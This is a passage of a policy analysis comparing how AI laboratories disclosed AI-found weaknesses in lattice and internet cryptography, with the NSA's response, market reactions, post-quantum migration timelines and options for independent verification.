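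Soghoian agrees with the laboratories that stopping the research would be a mistake. Yet Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused it at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Two people familiar with the matter said the agency was also considering having researchers get security clearances and show it any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

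### Comparing the two cases

| Step | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim | Exact theorems with computer-checked proofs | "Weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" |
| Tell those who can act | Several cryptographers, two weeks before publication | The US government months before, and later Britain and at least one large internet company |
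| Get an outside review | CIRG published an assessment | Britain called the discovery valid, but no independent cryptographer has published a review |
| Announce an action | Continue the move to post-quantum encryption | Make the move much faster, starting with a list of things to check |
| Set a date or condition | Not needed | None |
| Publish or explain | Published in full | Partly explained |

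Anthropic handled the lattice results better, but those results were also much easier to handle, because nobody can run the attack and Anthropic could publish everything. It would be unfair to blame the companies for not publishing an attack on encryption in current use. They could still have set a condition for the next release and arranged a public verdict from independent reviewers.

The British confirmation only partly fills the gap. The NCSC has expert staff and no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. But Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about the finders to the NSA. He did not say publicly whether his experts had checked the mathematics. If they relied on the NSA's analysis, the British statement adds little to the American one.

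#### Belief

In December, many people were ready to believe the warning that something was badly wrong, because two rival companies had made similar discoveries and two governments had vouched for them. But since people didn't know what was wrong, they also believed things for which there was no evidence. This was a more serious problem than disbelief, which is what a claimant who withholds a method usually worries about.

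The lattice papers replaced a vague rumour with a result that experts could explain, but they still left the public with an incomplete picture. On 1 December, a reader could reasonably conclude that the rumours had been about lattices and that there was nothing to worry about. Anthropic already knew of the other weaknesses, and the next day's notices showed that this conclusion was wrong. CIRG's assessment of the lattice results was accurate, but readers can mistake reassurance about one discovery for reassurance about all of them. A sentence saying that the assessment covered no other research would have helped.

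#### Panic

Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low by 3 December. Reuters attributed the fall to the government's announcement. Some investors may have sold for other reasons, but the warning gave investors little help in judging the risk. They could read Valsorda's analysis, Prince's broader warning and the government's reassurance, but these supported different conclusions.

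A fuller statement on 2 December could have prevented some of the confusion. The government could have said that the discovery was separate from the lattice papers and that ordinary criminals were not expected to exploit it. Britain said both things a day later, so they were evidently safe to publish.

#### Leakage

The contents of the lattice papers apparently stayed private for the full 14 days, even though word spread that an important result existed. Anthropic kept them secret only for a short, planned period, which is much easier than keeping a secret indefinitely.

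The companies kept the other weaknesses secret for months. By late November rumours were circulating, and within hours of the official advice people were publishing guesses about the target. By 6 December there was no public sign that anyone outside the briefed groups had the method. That is reassuring but can't rule out theft, since a foreign intelligence agency that stole the method would keep quiet.

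#### Defensive action

After the lattice papers, CIRG and Ryan mostly advised people to stay on course, so there was little new action to measure. The December warning had a larger effect. Google and Mozilla sped up their plans, and Cloudflare moved its target for finishing the switch from 2029 to 2027. Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, aims to offer quantum-resistant ones from early February.

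NIST's response may affect even more organizations. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), as recently as October NIST planned to wait until after 2030 to discourage the use of RSA and elliptic curves. Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a more aggressive timetable. Britain has kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional.

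Large companies therefore acted within days without seeing the attack, which supports the laboratories' view that defenders don't need the method. But these companies have cryptographers on staff, and some had been briefed. A security executive quoted by Otto expected critical infrastructure and organizations with little money or staff to have the hardest time keeping up. Their response will be the real test of the laboratories' view, but nobody could know by 6 December whether they would act.

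### Which proof was available?

A claimant can sometimes prove a discovery by solving a public challenge. In July Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had recovered working signing keys from two public challenges for HAWK, a proposed signature system. The recovery took a few hours on one server, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). HAWK was only a candidate for a NIST standard, and the attack affected no system in use, so Anthropic could prove its claim without endangering anyone.

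Neither a public challenge nor a zero-knowledge proof would suit the December weaknesses while the companies want to hide which system is affected. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken any encryption. If so, they may also be unable to solve a challenge yet. They could use both methods later if they name the algorithm.

Each company could publish a commitment to its report now. This would make it harder to exaggerate or play down the finding later, though it would not show that the claim was true. The joint statement does not mention a commitment.

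An independent review would do more. CIRG's members have already handled one secret result, and a few of them could read the new findings and publish answers to three questions:

- Are the weaknesses real?
- Do they agree that there is no immediate threat to the public?
- Is the official advice enough to protect people who follow it?

Yes-or-no answers to these questions would tell attackers almost nothing new. If the last answer were no, the reviewers could give the government the details first and publish their disagreement after it had corrected the advice.

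The NSA's proposed rules could make such a review harder. American security clearances normally go only to US citizens, and several CIRG members work in France, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore. If the NSA required clearances for reviewers as well as researchers, it could exclude some of the people best able to reassure other countries that the warning is sound.
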